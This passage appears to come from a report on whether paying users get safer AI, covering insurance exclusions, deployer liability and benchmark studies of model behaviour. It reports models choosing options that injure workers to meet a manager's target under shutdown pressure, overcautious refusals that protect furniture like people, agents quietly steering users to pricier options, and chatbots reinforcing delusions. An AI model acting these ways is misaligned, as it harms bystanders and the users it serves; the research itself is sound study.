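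Insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force, according to the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. These figures count permissions to use a clause, not policies that contain one. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the clauses but did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

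Insurers reasonably worry about many claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. But John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted that there had been few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Most AI lawsuits have been about matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so some insurers are excluding physical injuries before many people have claimed for them.

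An exclusion doesn't cancel the deployer's duty to pay a victim. A large company that loses its cover has to pay from its own funds, which may make it more careful, but a small one may be unable to pay. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the set of new ISO forms that included the AI clauses also included a punitive damages exclusion. That could make punitive damages a stronger deterrent for a rich company that sends risk to poorer streets, because it could not pass them on to its insurer.

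### Buying the cover back

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents to act for them. It pays for the business's own losses and for claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, gives unsafe answers or discriminates, among other failures (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). In Britain, Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux offer home humanoid robot insurance that includes liability cover, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

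Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators have not approved its prices and wording, and that no state guarantee fund will pay claims if the insurer fails. Erin Kenneally said in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought any kind of AI policy. Her company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, so she has an interest in the market growing, but her claim is plausible because the products are so new.

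Car insurance, by contrast, is starting to cost less when software drives. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges half price for each mile a Tesla drives itself (Phillips, 2026, *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile*). In October it extended the offer to Teslas with older computers, in states including Arizona and Colorado (Lemonade, 2026). Other insurers are more cautious. Their trade association, NAMIC, wants reliable data on crash frequency, severity and causes, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

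This kind of discount rewards reductions in what the insurer pays, which don't always match reductions in harm. Suppose one software update would prevent a single death with a $6 million award, and another would prevent two deaths with awards of $2 million each. The first would save the insurer $6 million and the second $4 million, so an insurer that set prices purely by cost would offer the larger discount for the update that saves fewer lives.

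### When the deployer can't pay

A bystander can win a case and still receive only a small part of the award. Suppose a small delivery company has no insurance for a fatal crash and owns $1 million of equipment. It owes $700,000 to a bank, which has first claim on the equipment, and $100,000 to suppliers. If a court awards the cleaner's family $2 million, the company goes bankrupt, and the family and the suppliers share the remaining $300,000 in proportion to what each is owed. Before legal costs, the cleaner's family would receive about $286,000. The banker's family, if awarded $6 million, would receive about $295,000.

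The two families now have almost equal protection, but both have very little. The owners had only $200,000 of their own in the company, and the law usually protects their homes and savings. A fatal crash therefore costs them at most $200,000, whoever dies. That averages at most 20 cents a trip, so the $4 detour isn't worth it to them on either street.

The family could also sue the vehicle's manufacturer or the company that developed the software, but they would usually have to show that the product was defective or that the company had been careless. If they can't, they may have to rely on the victim's own insurance. American drivers can buy coverage against being hit by someone uninsured, and it often protects them on foot too. Few people have similar coverage for harm from a household robot or a chatbot's advice, which leaves ordinary health, disability and life insurance, and a banker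 is more likely to have these than a cleaner.

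## Whose safety do language models favour when they must choose?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, learn from large amounts of text and then from further training by their developers. Researchers have to give them choices to see whose safety they favour, because the models contain no list of what each person's safety is worth.

### What developers tell their models

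Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's document, called a constitution, names three "principals" whose instructions its Claude models should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. Bystanders are not principals, but Claude is still meant to give them some consideration. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect other people.

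OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care means attending to the circumstances of "those affected", who could include people who have never used the product.

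The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told models to prefer actions that cause little disruption to both users and non-users, and barred them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one of its examples, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the right answer is that the free plan may be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these rules probably survive in some form.

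Both companies sort people by role, and subscribers and free users have the same role. But money can matter indirectly, because in the 2025 Spec, instructions from developers, who are OpenAI's business customers, override instructions from users. A company that built a health service on the model could tell it to put subscribers first in the queue for a nurse, unless one of OpenAI's fixed rules forbade it. Those rules cover direct physical harm, and it is unclear whether making free users wait longer would count.

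These documents are also statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so a company could train an impartial model and still give free users a weaker one.

### Meeting a target by hurting people

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when a deployer's goals conflict with other people's safety. The model plays a manager who has a target to meet and must choose between two options. In one scenario it runs a farm, where one option raises the crop yield but injures some workers, and the other protects the workers but misses the target. To put pressure on the model, the scenarios make the harm rare and hard to trace, include a risk of shutdown if the model fails, and feature competitors who already do the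 harmful thing.

A second set of scenarios puts only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture at risk. A sensible manager would accept the damage, so this set shows whether a model protects people or just avoids anything that sounds harmful.

| Model | Chose the option that was safe for people | Met the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
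| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks like the safest of these models, but it was too cautious, protecting furniture almost as carefully as people. GPT-4o erred the other way and usually chose to hurt people. The models' judgements of which option was more harmful generally matched those of human judges, so the researchers attribute the harmful choices to the models' priorities rather than a failure to recognise harm. Adding a sentence that stressed the importance of the goal lowered some models' safety scores by ten points or more.

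GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were more likely to choose the harmful option when it brought a larger gain, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. If the gain were subscription income, a model like GPT-4o might accept more danger to non-subscribers as subscriptions became more valuable. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also forces a choice between two options, when a real manager would often look for a third.

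### Choosing between two patients

ManagerBench measures how models weigh people's safety against a goal, but not whether they favour some people over others. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested this by asking a version of GPT-5 to choose which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as a place on a home monitoring programme or an earlier appointment with a specialist. They collected 30,618 choices across seven scenarios in October 2025.

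In the model's instructions, both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. They differed in age, race, gender, appearance, job, fame, connections to the hospital's leaders and donations to the hospital. Real hospitals sometimes give donors and well-connected patients quicker care, but the model favoured patients without those advantages.

Gandhi and Balas report their results mainly as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds by another's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4. Major donors had an odds ratio of 0.092 compared with patients who had given nothing, which means their odds of getting the place were about one-eleventh as high.

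| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Chance of being chosen over that patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status job | Hourly or service job | 0.064 | 31% |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.092 | 32% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.121 | 31% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.234 | 41% |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service job | 0.679 | 47% |
| Black | White | 8.07 | 66% |
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | 81% |

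The last two columns seem to disagree because the model strongly preferred whichever patient it read about first, choosing that patient in 77 per cent of all comparisons. An odds ratio of 0.092 would normally cut an even chance to about 8 per cent, not 32.

Suppose a model chooses the first of two identical patients 95 times in 100, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the first patient is a major donor, the odds are multiplied by 0.092 and fall to about 1.75 to 1, which is still a 64 per cent chance of being chosen. If the donor is listed second, the chance falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The donor's average chance across the two orders is about 32 per cent. The order of the list could therefore matter as much as anything in a patient's description, and a hospital that listed patients alphabetically could end up favouring those whose names come early in the alphabet.

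The model favoured unemployed patients slightly less than people in hourly jobs, so its choices don't follow a simple rule of helping the worst off. It may have treated high-status jobs as a sign that people needed less help. That would explain why the penalty for such jobs was largest when the model was allocating a financial support package. But the penalty appeared in all seven scenarios, including those where money had little obvious relevance.

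These results come from one model on one day. The model also had to choose one patient, even though a coin toss would be a good way to decide between two with equal claims. When nothing else separates two people, a slight preference can decide every case, so Gandhi and Balas think their design probably exaggerates what would happen in a hospital. Still, the preferences were fairly stable. When they repeated a question, the model gave its usual answer 93 per cent of the time.

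### Advice on one patient at a time

Other experiments have found models favouring the rich. *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar et al., 2025) examined more than 1.7 million answers from nine models and found differences in triage, testing and treatment that had no clinical justification. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. In a 2026 simulation of insurance approvals, models also favoured richer patients.

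The results most likely differ because Gandhi and Balas put two patients side by side. When a model has to give one place to either a hedge fund manager or a shop worker, choosing by wealth might look unfair, and developers train models to avoid that sort of unfairness. When the hedge fund manager is the only patient, no one else loses out, and the model may recommend a scan because doctors in its training data ordered more scans for similar patients, or on the assumption that this patient can pay.

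The decisions also differed. Giving one patient a place on a programme denies that place to another, whereas a model can recommend a scan for every patient. Gandhi and Balas also told their model that the patients' needs were equal, which may have led it to focus on the other details in the descriptions. They tested one model and Omar and colleagues tested nine, so some of the difference in results may come from the models.

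Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same model the same patients one at a time and then in pairs. If the model recommended more care for rich patients when it saw them one at a time but chose poor patients in pairs, the form of the question would be responsible. A hospital would then need to test its system with the form of question it planned to use. A chatbot usually advises one person at a time, while a system that manages a waiting list compares people. Some systems score each patient separately and then sort the scores, so any bias towards rich patients in the scores would carry over into the queue.

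### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out how models value lives in different countries. They gave a model two descriptions of the world and asked which it preferred, then swapped the order and asked again. From many such answers, they estimated how much the model valued each outcome. For lives in country *X*, they fitted the value of *N* lives to the curve

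*U(N) = a · ln N + b*

Here *a* measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of lives, and *b* measures how much it favours that country in general. Outcomes with the same value are equally preferred, so the curves for two countries give an exchange rate between lives in them. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above American ones. If asked directly, it might answer that it has no such preference.

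An official value of a statistical life that rises with income would put American lives far above Pakistani ones, so GPT-4o was not simply copying how economists price risk. It wasn't ranking countries from poorest to richest either, because Japan, a rich country, doesn't fit that order.

The ten-to-one figure may be weaker evidence about Japan than it seems. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. For a difference of 1.15, the exchange rate is about 10 if *a* is 0.5, but only 1.8 if *a* is 2. A model whose choices barely depend on how many people are involved can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a mild preference. People's survey answers about small risks have a similar weakness.

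Stating a preference between two worlds is also different from making a decision that affects someone. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option they had seemed to value most a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is enough to take the preferences seriously, but not to conclude that GPT-4o would have let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person.

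### The price of an hour

Money has a clearer effect on how models value people's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The prompts differed only in the user's country, one of 193, and in the offer, which rose from $1 to $25 in small steps. The offer at which a model switched from refusing to accepting was its price for that user's hour.

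The models' average price was $12.20 for a European and $7.50 for an African. The relative gap was much wider in some models. GLM-5.2, from a Chinese developer, averaged $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa. Differences in average income explained more than 80 per cent of the variation between countries in prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

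Some of these prices depended heavily on the wording of the question. Under one version, Mistral Large 3's price was $25 in every country, the most the experiment allowed. That limit could also hide larger differences between countries, because prices of $60 for a Swiss user and $30 for a Portuguese one would both be recorded as $25.

Different prices are sometimes reasonable. An hour's lost wages are worth more in Switzerland than in Malawi, and a user in Malawi might accept an offer that a Swiss user would refuse. But suppose an online clinic must delay one of two patients by an hour, and its AI scheduler picks whoever is cheaper to compensate. At GLM-5.2's average prices, it would delay the patient in Africa rather than the one in Europe, even if both had the same symptoms. Nobody at the clinic would have decided that African patients should wait longer, and the delay could harm them if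 the appointment was urgent.

### Agents that guess how rich their user is

He and colleagues told the models where each user lived, but an AI agent with access to someone's email can infer far more. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which agents built on 13 models helped invented users choose a flight, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme. Half of the 32 users were wealthy and half were in financial trouble. They all made the same kinds of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from the same 200 options at the same prices.

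Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor ones, though nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Compared with an agent given no information about the user, agents given that information recommended flights that were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. For insurance, the price rose by $172 a month for wealthy users but fell by only $14 for poor ones, a decrease too small to distinguish from chance.

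The insurance result matters most for safety. The agents tended to steer wealthy users towards more expensive plans with more comprehensive cover and lower deductibles, the amounts patients pay before their insurer contributes. That may be what those users would have wanted, and it took nothing away from anyone else, since under the non-payer test the poorer users were about as well off as if the agent had advised only them.

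The models' behaviour was harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available. When the request included a maximum price in dollars, the gap almost closed for most of the stronger models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

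This behaviour doesn't clearly break OpenAI's rule against seeking revenue, because the extra money would go to an airline or an insurer. But it shows that a model can act against the person it works for without anyone paying it to. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agent may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for somebody with that much money.

The effect of hiding information from the agents depended on which information was hidden. Blocking financial details nearly eliminated the gap for flights, but blocking the user's job widened Claude Opus 4.8's gap for insurance by 12 per cent, apparently because the agent relied more on the financial details that remained. Gaps also appeared when agents could read only emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 for flights after reading two emails and $91 after reading the whole inbox, probably because it nearly always opened the two financial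 emails first.

The experiment used invented users and only single requests, so the gaps might be smaller in real inboxes. But a system that gives some people more protection has to be able to tell who they are, and these agents could do that without a customer database. A company that wanted to offer more safety to people likely to pay for it could use the same clues to find them.

### Testing payment directly

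None of these experiments varied whether a person pays the AI's provider. Gandhi and Balas came closest, since a major donor has given money to the hospital that would deploy the model. But a donation to the hospital doesn't buy a service from the AI's provider. Priyanshu and colleagues varied how much money people had, but that doesn't determine whether someone subscribes to a chatbot or uses the free version.

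A direct test could use an AI health service that reads patients' messages and decides how quickly a nurse should see each patient. Researchers would write several hundred messages and give each one to the same model three times, with a note that the patient is on the paid plan, with a note that the patient is on the free plan, and with no mention of a plan. The instructions would say that both plans include the same emergency care, so the model would have no legitimate reason to treat paid and free patients differently.

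The version with no plan shows whether the model gives paying patients extra help or makes free patients worse off. In the first case, paying patients get a nurse sooner than unlabelled patients, while free patients wait as long as unlabelled ones. In the second, free patients wait longer than unlabelled patients.

The researchers would also need to vary income separately from payment, by describing some subscribers as poor and some free users as rich. Otherwise the model might treat "paid plan" as a sign of wealth, and the experiment would repeat Omar and colleagues' work. In half the trials, the deployer's instructions could include a subscription revenue target. If the model favoured payers only in those trials, that would suggest it was serving the deployer's goal, as models did in ManagerBench. The preference would more likely come from training if it appeared even without the target.

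The same patients should also appear in pairs competing for one appointment, with a coin toss allowed as an answer and the order reversed half the time. This would show whether models favour payers when patients are presented one at a time but penalise them when patients are presented in pairs, as the medical studies suggest models might do with rich patients.

Bystanders need a different test because they don't send messages to the service. An agent could plan a route for a delivery drone that might fall on the houses below. It would have a map of which households subscribe to the delivery company and choose between two routes, one over subscribers' homes and one over their neighbours'. Both routes would be the same length and cross the same number of homes. An impartial agent would choose each route about half the time. An agent that consistently chose the route over the neighbours' homes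 would be shifting the risk of harm onto people who hadn't paid.

Even a small preference could affect many people in a service with millions of users, so the experiment would have to be large enough to detect one. Suppose the model sends 52 per cent of paying patients to a nurse the same day, and 50 per cent of non-paying patients. Researchers would need about 9,800 independent trials per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. This is feasible, since Gandhi and Balas ran three times as many on a single model. Repeating the experiment with several models and wordings would matter more than adding trials, because a change of wording was enough to make Mistral Large 3 value everyone's time equally.

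## Do people who pay already get safer AI?

Even if a model treats everyone alike, people who don't pay may be less safe if the company gives them a worse model. The test that sent psychotic messages to ChatGPT directly compared a free and a paid product, but its main result is easy to misread.

### ChatGPT and psychosis

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. They paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In one pair, reported by The Washington Times (2026), the psychotic message is from a woman who suspects that a clone has replaced her husband, and the control is from a woman who wants to confront her husband about a possible affair. ChatGPT answered the message about the clone by offering to help her "spot the clues".

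On 28 and 29 August 2025, Shen and colleagues sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT. These were GPT-5 Auto, the default for subscribers; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version that anyone could use without an account. Two clinicians rated the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written them. When the two ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the more lenient one.

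In the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 25.84 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages (95 per cent confidence interval 12.45 to 53.66). In GPT-5, they were 8.53 times as high (3.05 to 23.84). Each figure compares two kinds of message within one version. A headline such as Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, can leave readers thinking that the free version was 26 times worse than the paid one, which the study did not find.

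Dividing the free version's odds ratio of 25.84 by GPT-5's 8.53 gives about 3, which is a better measure of the gap between them. If both versions handled control messages equally well, the odds of a worse rating for a psychotic message were about three times as high in the free version. For example, if 5 per cent of control messages in each version got a less than fully appropriate answer, the odds ratios would imply that about 58 per cent of psychotic messages got one in the free version and 31 per cent in GPT-5. That is a large difference, but the free version would give such answers less than twice as often.

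Some news reports give 43 for the free version instead of 26. Both numbers come from the same data, and NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a summary for clinicians, includes both. Analysing all three versions together gave 26 for the free version. Analysing each version separately gave 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5.

Shen and colleagues directly tested the gap between the free version and GPT-5. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 5 times in 1,000, so the evidence points to a real difference even though their confidence intervals overlap in both analyses. The study found no clear difference between the free version and GPT-4o, or between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A subscriber who preferred the older GPT-4o was therefore paying for no detectable extra safety, though a study of this size could miss a modest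 improvement.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers, so about 17 in 18 did not pay. Some of those non-paying users had free accounts, which the study did not test. The study also used single messages, and Jutla thinks it may have understated the danger because chatbots tend to get worse in long conversations, which feature in many reported cases.

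### Newer models

OpenAI has released many models since that test, and some handle delusions better. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested models in conversations of up to 116 turns with a simulated user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest answers, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer ones.

Newer models have not done better on every test, however. *Beyond Simulations* reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12 per cent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 to 29 per cent. In the same study, Ash, a rival mental-health chatbot, did much better than all three.

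Real conversations show a similar pattern. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated about one in five as high-risk, often because ChatGPT gave harmful advice or failed to send someone to a doctor. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder problems to the newer models, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the same kinds of question and the same users over time.

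If newer models are riskier, a company that keeps free users on an old one to save money might accidentally protect them. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that "mini" models, which are smaller and cheaper to run, were riskier than the full-sized ones. Free users who are given a mini model might therefore be less safe. The study did not compare subscribers with free users, so it can't show which effect is larger.

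A chatbot's safety can depend more on which company makes it than on whether the user pays. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with troubled teenagers, using settings meant to resemble the free versions of some popular products. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 per cent of the safety checks and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4 per cent. The study did not compare free and paid versions of the same product, so these figures don't show what a subscription would add.

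### What a higher price buys

A business that builds its own service usually pays for a model by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more expensive models were less willing to do harm. It gave 30 models ordinary office tools and asked them to do something plainly wrong, such as hiding women's job applications or deleting evidence of a data breach. Each model received 108 requests in five languages, under six levels and kinds of social pressure and two sets of instructions, for a total of 194,400 trials.

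| Price per million tokens | Number of models | Median rate of harmful action | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Over $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0% to 1.50% |

The most expensive models were the safest, but safety did not improve steadily with price. The cheapest group had a lower median rate of harmful actions than the two groups above it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, at $0.24 per million tokens, acted harmfully in 0.56 per cent of trials, while Sabiá-4, at $3.25, did so in 1.22 per cent. The Qwen3 family accounted for much of the harmful behaviour in the middle groups, so the results may reflect who made a model more than what it cost.

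A low rate of harm is also less impressive if a model fails many legitimate tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions, but it completed only 61 of 110 legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 and also took no harmful actions.

Even so, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave repeated harmful responses in 35.8 per cent of simulated crisis conversations, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who pays for a model that refuses to break the law may still get one that responds harmfully to a suicidal customer.

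Language made a large difference among the cheapest models. When their instructions stressed ethics, these models acted harmfully in 0.81 per cent of English trials and 8.43 per cent of Hindi ones, though a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, accounted for about half of the Hindi figure. The rate for the most expensive group was 0.05 per cent or less in every language. If that pattern holds more widely, a Hindi-speaking business would gain more safety from an expensive model than an English-speaking one would.

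The people most at risk in these trials did not choose the model. If an employer saves money by picking a cheap model that removes women from a list of applicants, those women lose their chance at the job. Under the non-payer test, a better model would protect them without their paying anything, but the employer decides whether to buy it.

### Why cheaper AI can be less safe

A free product may be less safe simply because the company saves money by using a smaller model. A small model may recognise an open threat of suicide but miss a less obvious warning sign, such as a teenager's remark about giving away a favourite guitar.

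The company can also save money by letting the model do less reasoning before it answers. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that several chatbots wrote before replying to teenagers. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, the reply failed the relevant check 66 per cent of the time. When it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, the reply still failed 58 per cent of the time. When it did both, the failure rate was 14 per cent. Some of the cases with complete plans were probably easier, but the result suggests that a model with too little time to plan could be less safe even if it identifies the risk.

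Some safeguards are just written instructions. Mock and colleagues cut the average failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent by telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and explaining how to respond safely. In Lumen-bench, instructions to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests cut harmful actions from 13.64 to 2.76 per cent. Because such instructions would cost little, companies could easily extend them to free users.

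Instructions can't entirely replace a better model. With the teenager instructions, chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in about half of the relevant cases, but they became much less likely to encourage emotional dependence, which the instructions explicitly told them to avoid.

### Paying for driver assistance and deepfake removal

In January 2026 Tesla stopped including automatic steering as standard on new Model 3 and Model Y cars in the United States. Buyers who wanted it had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that still needs a driver's supervision, for $99 a month. Those who did not subscribe still got automatic emergency braking and cruise control that adjusts to traffic.

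Automatic steering that drivers pay extra for may be more of a convenience than a safety feature. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that such partial automation prevents crashes. Emergency braking is better established as a safety feature. Moving it to a subscription would be more worrying, because pedestrians' safety would depend on whether the driver had kept up the payments. Tesla sells both the car and the software, so it would be charging drivers to reduce a danger that its own product creates.

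Deepfakes are a different case because the company that gets them removed often did not make them. Commercial services search the internet for faked images, video or audio of a customer and ask websites to take them down. Someone who doesn't pay can still search and complain, but will probably find fewer fakes and find them later. Removing a fake can also protect people who didn't pay for it, such as patients who might have believed a deepfake of a doctor selling a bogus cancer cure.

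Some protection against deepfakes is free but available only to certain people. In October 2025 YouTube began offering a free tool that finds videos imitating a creator's face and lets the creator request their removal. At first, only members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos, were eligible. They also had to provide an identity document and a video of themselves. YouTube's owner, Google, also makes some of the AI video generators that create the need for this protection.

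### Who pays when a chatbot copies

Suppose a company publishes an advertisement written by ChatGPT, and a novelist sues because it copies a passage from their book. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover such copyright claims, for organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare and for developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The indemnity has no separate price, and the terms contain no equivalent for people on consumer plans, including those who pay.

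Whether a customer gets an indemnity therefore depends on the type of contract, not simply the amount paid. A person might subscribe to ChatGPT for years without an indemnity, while a developer with a small project gets one. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features or should have known that the text was copied, and it excludes experimental features. Microsoft offered similar protection to paying customers in September 2023, and IBM and Google soon followed, according to Mondaq.

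OpenAI helps create this risk, because its model produces the copied text. The indemnity protects the business from a bill but doesn't make copying less likely. It may still help the novelist, who is more likely to receive compensation from OpenAI than from a small company with no money.

OpenAI does not offer the same protection when an AI agent acts for someone. Its terms make users responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases. A bystander harmed by an agent may therefore have to depend on whatever money or insurance the user has.

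### Paying for privacy

Google has sold privacy in a similar way to developers who use its Gemini models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use free customers' messages to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them after Google had unlinked them from the customer's account. Google did not use paying customers' messages for that purpose. Any use that Google charged for counted as paid, so developers could get the stronger terms by paying for ordinary use.

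Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which are more recent, make a similar distinction. They warn users of the free Starter Edition not to submit confidential information, because reviewers may read it. Users can opt out of having future submissions train Google's models.

Here the customer pays the company to limit what the company itself does. Non-payers face a greater risk that someone will see their private information, and their messages may help improve a product that subscribers also use. But Google's 2024 terms gave free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the same data protection as paying customers. Google could evidently provide this protection without charging each user, and probably did so there because privacy law is stricter.

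### Weaker agents and worse deals

AI agents can also cost people money by bargaining badly for them. In December 2025, Anthropic let 69 employees use Claude agents to trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

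For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are sizeable differences given an average price of about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Much of what a user gains from a better bargaining agent comes at the other party's expense, unlike the gains from a better medical chatbot. If a seller upgrades to Opus, the buyer pays more. If the buyer then upgrades too, Anthropic's averages suggest that the price returns to within about 25 cents of its original level. Both are then paying more for their agents and neither is noticeably better off, as in the arms race in heavy cars.

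A better agent may help shops more than their customers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over products such as electronics, cars and houses. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Someone with a weak agent might therefore lose more from a shop's upgrade than they could win back by buying a better agent.

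Weak agents can also agree to plainly bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply contracts, at least one side accepted a loss in 22.4 per cent of deals between agents using basic models. The figure was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the most advanced. If an injured person used a weak agent to negotiate with an insurer, it could settle for far too little.

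*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everybody a basic agent or to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability. A basic agent would help only if it kept up with the agents businesses use. Matching would prevent some one-sided bargains, but a customer with a weak agent might be unable to deal with a shop that had only a strong one.

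People may not know they need a better agent. Anthropic employees rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

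## Who is defended first against AI-enabled cyberattacks?

A hospital that gets a good security model six months after criminals get one could lose its patients' records, even if it pays full price and uses the model well. That is a more serious loss than the few dollars someone with a weak bargaining agent may lose on a bicycle.

### Why a few months matter

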